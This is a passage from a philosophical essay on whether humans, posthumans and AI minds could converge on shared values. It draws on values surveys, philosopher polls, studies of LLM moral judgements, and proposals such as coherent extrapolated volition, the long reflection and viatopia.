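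This comparison is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to reach a shared path by merging. Suppose that Kass and Pearce merged and the new mind believed that horror was the right response to a murder. Only one opinion would remain, but nobody would have changed Pearce's mind, because he would no longer be there to object. If he had died during the argument, nobody would say that he and Kass had agreed. A hivemind's unanimity is therefore not moral convergence. This does not refute Danaher and Petersen's claim that a hivemind could flourish, since they do not present hiveminds as a way to settle disputes.

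A defender could say that the real agreement came earlier, when both people consented to merge. That would be an agreement about a procedure, and they would first have to decide how much each contributed to the new mind's values. If Ruth merged with Daniel's thousand copies and every mind counted equally, almost nothing of her outlook would survive. If each original person counted equally, she would supply half. The same problem arises with votes, except that the loser in a merger cannot try again at the next election. People who refused to merge would also remain outside the hivemind, and several hiveminds could disagree with one another as nations do.

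The merged mind might still contain the original disagreement. Danaher and Petersen note that one person often has conflicting desires, and Bostrom suggests that the factions within a person may need norms of their own. A combination of Kass and Pearce could spend centuries undecided between a life that includes grief and a life of bliss. It might end the conflict by splitting into two people again if it could also divide, like Schwitzgebel's monster.

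A partial merger is a better route to agreement because everybody survives it. If Ruth doubted that Daniel's copies suffered during power cuts, she could share the experience of one of them and then return to her own life. That might correct her mistake faster than any argument. It would do less to change her ideals, such as her wish to stay biological. If she came back wanting to be software, the link might have conditioned her to want this without teaching her anything, as with Carlsmith's bliss machine. Danaher and Petersen think that members of a partial hivemind should be free to withdraw, but this protects Ruth only if the link leaves her able to want to withdraw.

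## What surveys of people and tests of AI models show about agreement

Nobody can yet link Ruth's mind to Daniel's to see whether their values become more alike, but surveys have recorded what people valued over the past forty years, as trade, travel and the internet brought human societies into much closer contact. Researchers have also asked people what they think of uploading and conscious machines, and have put moral questions to AI models. Living humans are far more alike than Ruth and a designed mind would be, so lasting disagreement among humans would be a reason to doubt that very different minds will agree.

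### National values since 1981

The World Values Survey has questioned about 450,000 people in 105 countries since 1981, on subjects such as religion, divorce and how to bring up children. Forethought gives the usual reading of the results, which is that people tend to become more secular, and to care less about survival and more about self-expression, as their countries industrialise and then move to a knowledge economy. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart attributed this change to prosperity, arguing that people who feel secure can put personal freedom ahead of obedience to the group. If he was right, people's values should converge in a posthuman society rich enough to make everyone secure.

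Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested whether countries' values are becoming more alike. They took answers from 406,185 people in 76 national cultures to the 40 questions about values that were asked in every round of the survey. They put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and measured how widely the averages were spread in each round. The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions, with the largest increases on questions about tolerance and personal freedom. Between the first round and the last, it grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia, and 42% on whether children should learn obedience.

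Australia and Pakistan, for example, once gave fairly similar answers about obedience. In their first surveys, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis called it an important quality in a child. In the most recent surveys, the figures were 18% and 49%. On a scale where 1 means divorce is always justifiable, Australia's average rose from 0.45 to 0.74, while Pakistan's rose only from 0.10 to 0.15.

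Prosperity had different effects in different places. Income per person in both Canada and Hong Kong was about $25,000 in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. Over that period, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both became more tolerant, as Inglehart would expect, but the gap between them grew by half. Countries can therefore follow a common trend without converging, if some move faster than others. But the share of people in Hong Kong who thought children should learn responsibility rose from 19% to 52%, which brought it close to Canada's 47%.

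Neighbouring countries' values were becoming more alike even as values across the world as a whole were moving apart. Jackson and Medvedev measured how strongly geographic closeness was related to similarity in values, and the figure rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the last, on a scale where 0 means no relation. Similar income was still a better predictor, at 0.59. Bernal expected the distances of space to keep groups of altered humans apart. The regional pattern fits his guess, but it comes from a single planet where messages arrive almost instantly.

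Countries whose citizens agreed more with one another also tended to differ more from the rest of the world. Swedes and Norwegians increasingly agree that divorce and abortion are acceptable, while people in China and Ghana have come to agree on other values. Something similar could happen among posthumans. If Daniel's thousand copies talked mostly to each other, they might come to agree with one another while moving further from Ruth's views.

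The effect was small, with the spread growing by an average of about 0.004 per round on the scale from 0 to 1. It has also been slowing. In 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values became more distinctive between the first two decades but not between the last two. Jackson and Medvedev add that 40 questions cannot cover everything people value, that the survey may miss groups such as indigenous peoples, and that the decades after decolonisation and the Cold War may have been unusual. Extending this trend into the distant future would be a mistake.

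The survey also provides little evidence about what people would think after reflection. Smith and Railton made claims about what people would want if they were fully informed, whereas interviewers record what people currently think. The survey does count against the simpler hope that wealth and contact will lead people to agree without much reflection.

### Why moral views changed in the past

The longer historical record looks more encouraging. Over the past few centuries, many societies abolished slavery, gave women the vote and adopted democracy, and most dictatorships now at least pretend to be democratic. If this happened because people became wiser and better educated, posthumans who were wiser still might go further in the same direction. But Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* warns that people absorb the values of their own time, so they would probably think history had been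 moving towards the truth whatever direction it had taken. The essay offers three other explanations for the change, which lead to different expectations about a posthuman society.

Liberal values may have spread largely by accident. If the industrial revolution had begun in China, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union the Cold War, they might be much more authoritarian. If values spread this way, posthuman values will depend on which group happens to gain power first. If Daniel's copies took over the economy, their descendants might see the spread of his values as moral progress, and the designed mind's descendants would think the same of its values if it had won instead.

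Economics may also explain the change. Perhaps liberal and egalitarian societies grew richer once they industrialised, and so became more common and influential. If so, values will change again to suit the next economy, and nobody knows in which direction. A government that depends on skilled workers has a practical reason to educate Ruth and let her choose her career. It would lose that reason if machines did all the work. Economic growth does not seem to be the whole explanation, since Canada and Hong Kong grew equally rich and still moved further apart on tolerance, though two places with the same income can have quite different economies.

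The third possibility is that people conformed because it benefited them. Sharing your trading partners' moral views makes business easier and war less likely. People can also come to sincerely believe in a rule they first accepted under pressure. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which for decades treated polygamy as a religious duty. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, its president announced a revelation that the practice should end, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

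On this account, posthumans would conform as long as they needed one another. Ruth and Daniel might adopt the same rules about copying while each had something the other wanted, and their grandchildren might believe in those rules. But a designed mind that could produce everything it needed would have no such reason to conform. The regional pattern in the World Values Survey fits this explanation fairly well, if people feel most pressure to agree with those they deal with most. The survey fits less well with the idea that globalisation makes everyone conform. After Jackson and Medvedev allowed for income and several other differences, the values of more globalised countries were no closer to the world average than those of other countries.

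These explanations do not rule out moral learning. Slavery was wrong, but countries that gave up the slave trade under British pressure may have come to believe this for reasons that had little to do with its truth. Anyone who projects the trend forward, however, has to show that its causes will persist. Many excluded groups won their rights by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens, which people kill at a rate of about 200 million a day, cannot use these methods, and neither can digital minds designed not to complain.

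People also disagree about whether the past few centuries were an improvement. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 they were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals. A total utilitarian, who thinks additional happy lives make the world better, may count the shift to smaller families as an enormous loss, because the United States would have more than a billion people if its birth rate had never fallen below four children per woman. Most people would not call this shift a moral disaster. So part of the apparent agreement about progress comes from choosing examples people already agree on.

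### What philosophers think about posthuman questions

Philosophers probably come closest to being a large group of people who reflect on values for a living. PhilPapers polled 1,785 of them in late 2020, and its *Survey Results* include several questions about enhanced or artificial minds. The percentages below count everyone who accepted an answer or leaned towards it. The rest were undecided, found the question unclear or preferred some other answer.

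| Question | Most common answer | Main alternative | Number answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a digital emulation replaced your brain, would you survive? | No, you would die: 54% | Yes: 27% | 1,016 |
| Would you choose immortality? | Yes: 45% | No: 41% | 1,113 |
| Is human genetic engineering permissible? | Yes: 64% | No: 19% | 1,059 |
| Will some future AI systems be conscious? | Yes: 39% | No: 27% | 1,092 |
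| Is moral realism or anti-realism correct? | Realism: 62% | Anti-realism: 26% | 1,719 |

The answers about uploading affect who counts as a party to any agreement. Most of these philosophers would say that Daniel died when he moved his mind onto a computer, and that each of the thousand beings now using his name is someone else. More than a quarter would say that he is still alive. Those in the majority could still think that the copies deserve energy, but not that they inherited Daniel's share just by being him. A vote would not settle the disagreement, and no obvious experiment would either, since the copies would remember being Daniel whether or not he had survived.

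The near tie over immortality is easier to accommodate, because one person can choose it while another refuses. Kass would reply, however, that a society full of ageless people changes life for everyone in it. The majority in favour of genetic engineering may be weaker than it looks, because the question did not say whether the engineering was meant to cure a disease or to produce a better musician. Habermas would have answered differently in those two cases.

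In the PhilPapers survey, 77% of respondents said they would not enter an "experience machine", which could give them any experiences they liked but would cut them off from real life, and 13% said they would. This suggests that most philosophers value something besides how their lives feel from the inside. It is not an objection to Pearce's programme of gene editing, because he wants people to go on living in the real world. On a related question, 53% thought that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, while 19% favoured the preference theory of wellbeing and 13% favoured hedonism.

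The majority for moral realism is little reason to expect convergence, because philosophers who agree that there is a moral truth disagree about what it is. About 32% favoured theories based on duties, 31% theories based on consequences and 37% theories based on character, and some chose more than one. Realists also disagree about what kind of thing a moral fact is. When PhilPapers offered a more detailed list, 32% said that moral facts are part of the natural world and 27% said that they are not.

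Philosophers' overall views also changed little in ten years. PhilPapers had run a similar survey in 2009, and among people who answered both times, support for most positions shifted by less than two percentage points. These are net figures, so some philosophers may have changed their minds in opposite directions, but that would not be convergence either. Parfit might reply that non-religious ethics is very young and that a decade is a very short time. That's a fair reply, but it means that the optimistic view cannot be tested for a long time.

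Only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, most of them worked in English-speaking countries, and the questions came from Western philosophy. Professional philosophers also don't represent the general public. Outside the profession, people who fear death tend to approve more of mind uploading, while those who believe in an afterlife or are easily disgusted tend to approve less. If feelings like these cause some of the disagreement, better arguments may not resolve it.

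### Forecasts and attitudes about digital minds

The public and AI researchers have fairly similar expectations about conscious machines. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and of a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that some AI system would have subjective experience by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's medians were 30% and 60%.

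The public and the researchers disagreed much more about whether anyone should build such systems. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never build them and 31% disagreed, while 17% of the researchers agreed and 59% disagreed. A clear majority of researchers also opposed a government ban, while the public was split. Answers depend a good deal on how the question is asked. In 2023, 69% of US adults supported a ban on sentient AI, whereas Dreksler and colleagues found no majority for one.

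Respondents then said how society should treat an AI system if they were confident that it had experiences. Strong majorities in both groups wanted it to behave honestly, treat others well and answer for its actions. Both groups were much less willing to give it freedom of expression, citizenship or a vote. About 49% of the public and 35% of the researchers would grant it "computing rights", such as maintenance and access to energy. In the three neighbours' dispute, then, many people would expect the designed mind to follow rules it had no say in making, without guaranteed access to energy, and it would have little reason to accept those terms if it had a choice.

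Some of this reluctance may come from doubt about whether such a mind exists. The survey told people to assume they were confident that it did, but in practice they might never be. The median member of each group wanted to be about two-thirds sure that an AI system had experiences before giving it at least some moral consideration, yet both groups thought there was only around a 60% chance that people would be able to tell. Two people with the same values could therefore treat the same machine very differently because one thinks it suffers and the other thinks it isn't conscious.

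Caviola and Saad asked their 67 experts to suppose that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median forecast was that digital minds would together be able to gain or lose as much wellbeing as a billion humans within five years of the first one's creation. The experts expected many of these minds to say they had experiences or deserved rights. They thought a substantial part of the public would believe that digital minds exist within ten years, but that society would be divided. They expected moderate support for protecting digital minds from harm and limited support for full civil rights.

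If those forecasts are roughly right, people would have to share power and resources with a very large new population while still arguing about whether its members were conscious. The experts were divided on whether a moratorium until 2040 would be a good thing, though they leaned slightly in favour, and they had no consensus on whether the lives of digital minds would be good on the whole. A sample with more people who consider digital minds impossible would presumably have disagreed even more.

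### Whether AI models move towards human judgements

Current AI models are the only non-human systems that can answer a questionnaire. Two recent studies seem to contradict each other about what happens to the models' moral judgements as the models improve.

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) compared the moral judgments of 21 models from six companies with those of a representative sample of Americans from an earlier study. The models read 116 short scenes and rated how wrong each act was from 0 to 4. Most of the acts violate one of the six "foundations" to which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt traces moral intuitions: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In one scene, a student copies a classmate's exam answers. In another, a girl takes the car after her curfew against her father's orders.

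The models ranked the different kinds of wrong in roughly the same order as people did. But they tended to judge harm, unfairness and restrictions on liberty more harshly than people, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity less harshly. The widest gap was over loyalty. Models from the same company gave similar answers. At almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average than the smaller ones, and they differed from it in much the same way, giving more weight to care, fairness and liberty and less to loyalty and authority.

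*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) found, by contrast, that larger models' choices were closer to people's. The Moral Machine was an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot save everyone. Takemoto gave 75 versions of AI models up to 10,000 similar dilemmas each, varying nine factors such as the age of the people at risk, their number, and whether they were crossing legally. For each model, he measured how much each factor affected its choices and how far those nine numbers were from the human averages.

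The distance *D* between a model and the human averages shrank as the model's number of parameters *S* (the adjustable values inside it) grew, following *D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10). A tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by about 21%, so a thousandfold increase would reduce it by about half. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer to the human averages, especially if they were small.

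Both results can be true because a larger model can match people better than a smaller one on one moral question and worse on another. Suppose that people rate a cruel act 3 out of 4 and a disloyal act 2. A small model might rate both acts 2, while a larger model rates the cruel act 3 and the disloyal act 1. The larger model's rating now matches people's on cruelty but no longer does on loyalty. A researcher who asked only whom a car should hit would miss the mismatch on loyalty, because the Moral Machine has no dilemmas about betraying a friend or disobeying a father.

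The human benchmarks also differ. Kirgis used Americans, whereas Takemoto used an average of volunteers from around the world. An average can also be a view that hardly anyone holds. For example, the average acceptance of divorce across Australia and Pakistan is about 0.45, and a model that gave this answer would match neither country.

Another difference is that Takemoto included some very small models. A model that picked its victims at random would score zero on all nine factors, far from people who strongly prefer to save the larger group. Once it could follow the question and answer consistently, it would move closer to people even without any real change in values. Takemoto found that distance from people varied less among larger models, and says that they may be converging on a shared moral outlook or may simply have become more consistent. Most of the models that Kirgis tested were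 large commercial products that could already follow such questions, so his results are less likely to reflect competence alone. However, he had only one human sample and could not tell which stage of training caused the drift. He suggests that companies train their models to be honest, and that honesty often conflicts with loyalty.

### Tests on cosmic norms

Some tests go beyond everyday morality and examine whether models would put the norms of Bostrom's hypothetical cosmic host ahead of human interests. A forum post from early 2026, *ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi*, reports on 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each, a model had to choose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following cosmic norms, whatever those might be.

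Without further instructions, Anthropic's Claude models leaned towards human welfare, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 towards reducing suffering. Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed cosmic norms the most often of these models, but only 18% of the time. When asked what mattered least, almost every model chose cosmic norms.

Researchers then gave the models a written set of principles, or constitution, to see whether it changed their answers. According to the project's page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, six artificial delegates wrote the constitutions. Five represented ethical traditions, such as those of Kant and the Kyoto School of Japanese philosophy, and one represented the cosmic host. A constitution that treated the host as 90% likely to exist raised Gemini 3 Pro's share of cosmic answers from 18% to 35%. Claude Opus 4.6's share changed by only three percentage points, or about one scenario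 in 30. The constitution also affected two models from the same company differently, making Claude Opus 4.5 focus more on suffering and moving Claude Sonnet 4.5 further towards cosmic norms.

A version that never mentioned aliens or simulations raised Gemini 3 Pro's share of cosmic answers by 25 points, an even larger effect. It instructed the model, in effect, to choose as if setting a policy for every agent that reasons in a similar way. An argument about cooperation might therefore change a model's answers without depending on belief in a cosmic host. But this version also left out a rule that gave preventing severe suffering absolute priority, and that omission alone may have been enough to cause the increase.

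These experiments are too small to support firm conclusions, since most of the results come from three runs per model. AI models also helped write the scenarios, and it is often unclear whether a model was responding to an argument or only to a style of writing. Putting a constitution in the prompt also influences a model much less than training does. The clearest finding is that models from different companies expressed different views when given the same text.

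The differences between companies' models may already be shrinking. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave answers closer to those of the Anthropic and OpenAI models than its predecessor did. In a May 2026 test of seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3, the models usually gave no definite advice when simply asked which jobs are morally best. When also told to pick an answer using their best judgment, they tended to answer as an effective altruist would. Few humans are effective altruists, so the models may be coming to agree with one another without agreeing with most people. Companies have since released more capable models, which could answer differently.

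### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Agreement between today's AI models is weak evidence about whether independent minds would agree, because the models learn from overlapping collections of human writing and their makers then train them further to give answers that people approve of. Two models may both judge cruelty to be worse than disloyalty, for example, because their training was similar.

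*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that descriptions of AI in the initial training text affect how well a model behaves, and that further training weakens this effect without removing it. So if many models came to favour cooperation with other kinds of mind, it might be because people had written a great deal about why AI should cooperate.

Disagreement between models is somewhat more informative, because it appears even though they were trained on much of the same text. But companies also choose how to train their models, so a difference between Claude and GPT may show only that employees at the two companies wanted different products. These tests also measure a model's answers to questions, which may not match its behavior. Like the amoralist, a system might give a good answer about fairness and then not act on it when allocating electricity.

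Better evidence would come from AI systems that had learned about the world without reading any human moral writing, and whose makers had not rewarded them for giving approved answers. If several of these systems, trained separately and in different environments, dealt with one another for a long time and worked out similar rules, the case for agreement among unlike minds would be much stronger. Even then, the rules might cover only what almost any society needs, such as keeping promises and not stealing, and the systems might still want to use the same solar plant for entirely different purposes.

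## Procedures proposed for finding a shared direction

Minds that agreed about promises and theft would still have to decide what to do with the solar plant. Several writers have proposed ways to find the right future instead of trying to name it themselves. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains the appeal with an example of two physicists whose figures for the mass of the electron differ by a factor of a million. Neither would want an AI to use the other's figure or a compromise between the two, but both could accept an AI that worked out the mass from the evidence, and would do so more easily before anyone knew the answer.

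Kass and Pearce have no agreed test for whether a blissful witness to a murder has lost anything, whereas physicists already agree that experiments settle their disputes. People therefore need some other reason to accept a procedure for settling moral disagreements, such as that it treats everyone fairly, but they also disagree about what is fair.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should do if its makers could give it any goal. He proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act only where those wishes agree. He did not want programmers to write in their own moral principles, because nobody could correct the AI if those principles were wrong.

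The AI would start with every human now alive. Yudkowsky's later account on Arbital gives them all equal weight, including young children and people in tribes that have never heard of AI. The AI would then predict how each person's wishes would change. In the simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but Yudkowsky calls box B Fred's volition.

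The AI would imagine a Fred who knew more, thought faster, was more the person he wished he were, and had grown up further together with everyone else. Fred's wish to be a better person matters if, for example, he decides to kill Steve. He says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. A Fred who had outgrown it would be horrified by the plan, so the AI should not count the killing as something he wants. The AI would also predict how people influence one another, because people learn kindness partly from others. Someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell would turn out differently.

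Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust predictions of a person's extrapolated wishes. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. For example, someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would refuse the banana if she had it and complain if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to her present self. She would agree at once with a short-distance wish, might need years of education to see the point of a medium-distance one, and could not make sense of a long-distance one.

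The AI then compares everyone's extrapolated wishes. They cohere to the extent that many people share them strongly and few strongly oppose them. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to make something happen, especially when the wish is distant. For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that people's remote future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

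### Three people and one shared wish

Suppose the AI consults only Ruth, Daniel before he uploads, and Mei, the engineer who hopes to build the designed mind. At first they agree on nothing. Daniel and Mei want to start a new reactor, and Ruth has no opinion about it. None of them knows that it would poison the valley. After extrapolation, their wishes look like this:

| Question | Ruth | Daniel | Mei |
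|---|---|---|---|
| Copying minds | Ban it | Let each person decide | Allow ten copies each |
| Building new kinds of mind | Never | After a long delay | Now |
| Using spare energy | Restore the forest | Run more copies | Run research computers |
| Starting the reactor | Strongly against | Strongly against | Strongly against |

The AI stops anyone from starting the reactor and otherwise leaves the three alone. They came to agree by learning a fact, without having to change what they cared about.

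But leaving them alone on everything else is not neutral, because where wishes do not cohere, the outcome may depend on who acts first. Daniel can now make his thousand copies, and once he does, Ruth can no longer have the world without copies that she wanted. Yudkowsky wants the AI to keep options open where humanity has not yet decided, but to keep Ruth's option open, it would have to stop Daniel from copying himself at all, which neither he nor Mei wants.

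In a milder example from Arbital, nearly everyone would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but they may never agree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the first outcome and leave the toppings to them. Leaving the choice to each person works for toppings but not for how many copies Daniel makes, because the copies use energy that others need.

If people's wishes did not cohere on anything, the AI should stop safely instead of guessing. Its programmers could then try another reasonable definition of what people want, but Yudkowsky would allow them only about three attempts, because programmers who made sixteen could keep going until they liked the result.

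He expected at least some coherence, reasoning that the wishes of two peoples who hate each other cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. But people can love everyone and still disagree about what would be good for them, as Kass and Pearce do. In a discussion of the forum post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, one contributor argues that coherence gets harder the further the AI extrapolates, because people's ideals for themselves differ so widely. The contributor would first find what people agree on and extrapolate only that. In the example above, this method would have missed the agreement about the reactor, because the three reached it only once they knew more.

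### Who has a say and who checks the answer

Yudkowsky meant coherent extrapolated volition as a first step, which extrapolated humanity could replace with a constitution, another procedure or nothing. He preferred a collective decision to an AI that gave each person whatever their own extrapolated self wanted, because a collective could later let everyone go their own way. People who started out separately would have no means of changing how their wishes fitted together. He also worried that an AI following a six-month-old's own volition might turn the baby into some kind of super-infant, since a baby that age has no wish to become an adult.

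Arbital uses similar reasoning to leave out animals, aliens and the dead. It argues that if they deserve a say, extrapolated humans will realise this and give them one, whereas programmers who included them by mistake might never be able to undo it. It adds that none of them can withdraw political support from the project. That is a reason to ignore the weak, so it fits badly with Arbital's main reason for including babies and isolated tribes, which is that ignoring powerless living people would be unkind.

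The designed mind could withdraw its support, but it would have no say unless humans gave it one. Ruth would rather it had never existed. Daniel's status after uploading is also unclear. Most philosophers in the PhilPapers survey think people do not survive uploading, and an AI that agreed might not count any of his copies as existing humans.

A commenter on Arbital lists other ways to weight people's wishes. Someone rich might prefer to weight them by present influence, someone old-fashioned might include everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might include future generations. The commenter argues that if the aim is to avoid a fight, the obvious method is to give each person enough influence that they gain nothing by fighting. Equal weights would instead take a great deal of influence from the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.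 The procedure was supposed to settle how people with different values should share the future, but its designers have to choose the weights first, which already answers part of that question.

Extrapolated humanity might also turn out to be cruel. Yudkowsky feared that if 80% of people remained selfish on reflection, they might let anyone with a computer create and torture minds, since they would lose nothing by it. He still refused to write a bill of rights into the AI, because he thought programmers who did so would be taking over the world. At most, he would allow a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. The judge might easily get it wrong, just as most opponents of slavery in 1800, if shown America in 2000, would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

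Arbital adds a stronger check, in which the extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the AI could veto those of humanity as a whole. After a veto, the AI would repeat the process without any parts of people that would ignore everyone else's wishes if given the power. This would help the tortured minds only if the contributors were kinder than the rest of humanity.

Even a fair-looking way of combining wishes can fail badly. In one proposal, people bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Thomas Cederborg described a case in which 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Even if the other 99% would all create heaven, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them, slightly worse than nothing, so they would give the 1% almost everything to avoid it. In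 2023 Yudkowsky accepted this as enough reason to reject the lottery. He added that humans of present ability probably should not try to carry out coherent extrapolated volition anyway, even with a long time to think about it.

### The long reflection

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord want people to live through humanity's moral growth rather than have an AI predict it, as Yudkowsky proposed. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord proposed that humanity should first reach existential security, meaning that the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. Humanity would then take its time to work out what kind of future it wants, a period he called the long reflection. It would make irreversible choices, such as settling the galaxy, only afterwards. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) cites a research agenda that suggests "perhaps tens of thousands of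 years" for this period, and MacAskill once mentioned a million.

Ord has calculated that humanity could wait at most millions of years before it lost an appreciable fraction of what it could achieve. On a linear view, humanity would lose almost none of that potential by delaying a thousand years, so the delay would be worthwhile even if it made a disastrous mistake only slightly less likely. Ruth could reasonably disagree, because if the delay applied to life extension, she would die long before it ended.

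A 2026 essay, *For A Deep Reflection*, argues that if people had settled the stars a few centuries ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and that people settling them today might take factory farming. Its author thinks AI could soon do more thinking in a few years than humans could in a thousand. That would shorten Ruth's wait, but she would have to accept conclusions she had little time to check. One reader replied that people find their moral mistakes by trying things, so they should reflect while they expand. Small trials would provide evidence, but a colony around a distant star is a poor choice for a trial because its inhabitants might refuse to stop.

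The economist Robin Hanson opposes the long reflection in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021). In passages reproduced in the forum post *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that many small choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. An authority that prevented such changes for centuries would need far more power than preventing a nuclear war takes, and would have to intrude much further into people's lives. He thinks it would deserve the name "world government". People would also get used to a static world and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every attempt, and the reflection might never end.

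A contributor to the same discussion argues that if scientists learned to stop ageing within a century, a government could hardly forbid people to live past 120 while philosophers spent a few thousand years deciding whether an ageless society was a good idea. The same government would have paid for research on Alzheimer's disease and drugs against ageing.

Ord calls Hanson's version a straw man. In the comments on Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he says that he and MacAskill would delay only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. They would adopt each one once they judged it worthwhile, without waiting for the whole reflection to end. Ord does not want a formal structure, because moral thinking has improved over the past three thousand years without one and a formal process might get stuck.

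This answers much of what Hanson says about ordinary change, but somebody would still have to stop any laboratory or colony ship that refused to wait. A world government could do that, or perhaps the leading powers acting together. It is also hard to say when a change becomes radical, and Hanson's argument about small choices applies here. Each new copy of Daniel might seem harmless, but a thousand of them would leave Ruth far outnumbered.

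The rules of the reflection would also favour some ways of life. MacAskill would let societies experiment, and would count people moving to a society as some evidence in its favour, but not faster economic growth or higher fertility. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* objects that this excludes several of the ways societies have competed, and that a ban on settling space would eventually limit resources. For Ruth, the exclusion would be the main attraction, since Daniel could not use his greater numbers as evidence that his way of life was better.

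Dai thinks the word "reflection" misdescribes the problem, because it suggests that people have merely lacked time to think. Dai would rather call the process a long self-correction. Among other flaws, humans are bad at philosophy and do not know it, care a great deal about status but seldom admit it, and are easy to manipulate with flattery or clever arguments. Ord regards reflection and self-correction as parts of the same thing, but would secure humanity before reflecting. Dai objects to that order, doubting that people with these flaws can be secure. They might wreck the process or end it too early out of overconfidence. Correcting people raises the question of who decides whether something like the capacity for grief is a flaw.

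### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one example of a viatopia (roughly, "by way of this place"), an intermediate stage that leaves society "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. Similarly, a teenager who has no idea what career she wants can still see that a good education would help.

MacAskill borrows from Rawls the idea of primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want, and suggests that societies have them too. His provisional list contains material abundance, scientific and technological capability, very low catastrophic risk, and the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition and to gain from trade. He thinks a viatopia should also be able to choose its direction. It would keep many futures possible, encourage and help people to reflect on their values,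 and arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time. It would also make decisions in ways that let people achieve as much as possible of what they value, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements.

He contrasts this with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims for it. Later generations have found such ideals repellent, from Plato's *Republic* onwards. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. Forethought argues that superintelligence will create many huge problems at once, and that people without a wider aim will not know which to tackle first. For instance, they might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to become wiser and better at coordinating.

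In practice, aiming for viatopia may differ little from piecemeal reform, because reformers already try to reduce poverty, war and the risk of disaster. The difference would matter most when a quick gain closed off later choices. During a labour shortage, for example, a piecemeal reformer might let Daniel copy himself freely, while a supporter of viatopia would first ask whether anyone could reverse the decision.

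The list is less neutral than it looks. Bernal and Pearce need advanced technology for the futures they want, but Kass thinks some of it would spoil human life even if everyone could use it safely. Keeping options open can also conflict with stability, since arrangements that nobody can easily overturn rule out some futures. People who disagree about which future is best will sometimes also disagree about whether a society is on track for it. One of Forethought's readers doubted that there was any "we" able to have the discussion, arguing that most people are unwilling or unable to take part and the rest agree on hardly anything important. Another suggested a viatopia "all the way down", a society that never settles on a final answer. Bernal and More would probably welcome that, but Pearce would want at least the abolition of suffering to be final.

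Other readers thought existing institutions might be enough. One argued that if governments kept any single superintelligence from dominating the market and taxed people for the harm they do to others, trade would produce a good future that nobody had designed. But the first theorem behind this argument shows only that, under ideal conditions, a market reaches an efficient outcome, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. An outcome where one person owns everything and eight billion live in misery can be efficient in this sense. A second theorem says that a market can reach any efficient outcome, including a fair one, if someone first redistributes wealth in the right way, but the neighbours disagree about what the right way is. The reader accepted that taxes and transfers would also be needed.

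The same reader suggested keeping many different kinds of civilisation, letting new kinds arise, and arranging for those with the greatest wellbeing to grow. Variety would protect against a single mistaken plan. But without intervention, the civilisations best at expanding would grow fastest, whether or not they had the greatest wellbeing. Some authority would have to measure and reward wellbeing, and a civilisation of Pearce's blissful minds would not accept the same measure as one that valued grief.

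### The patchwork quilt

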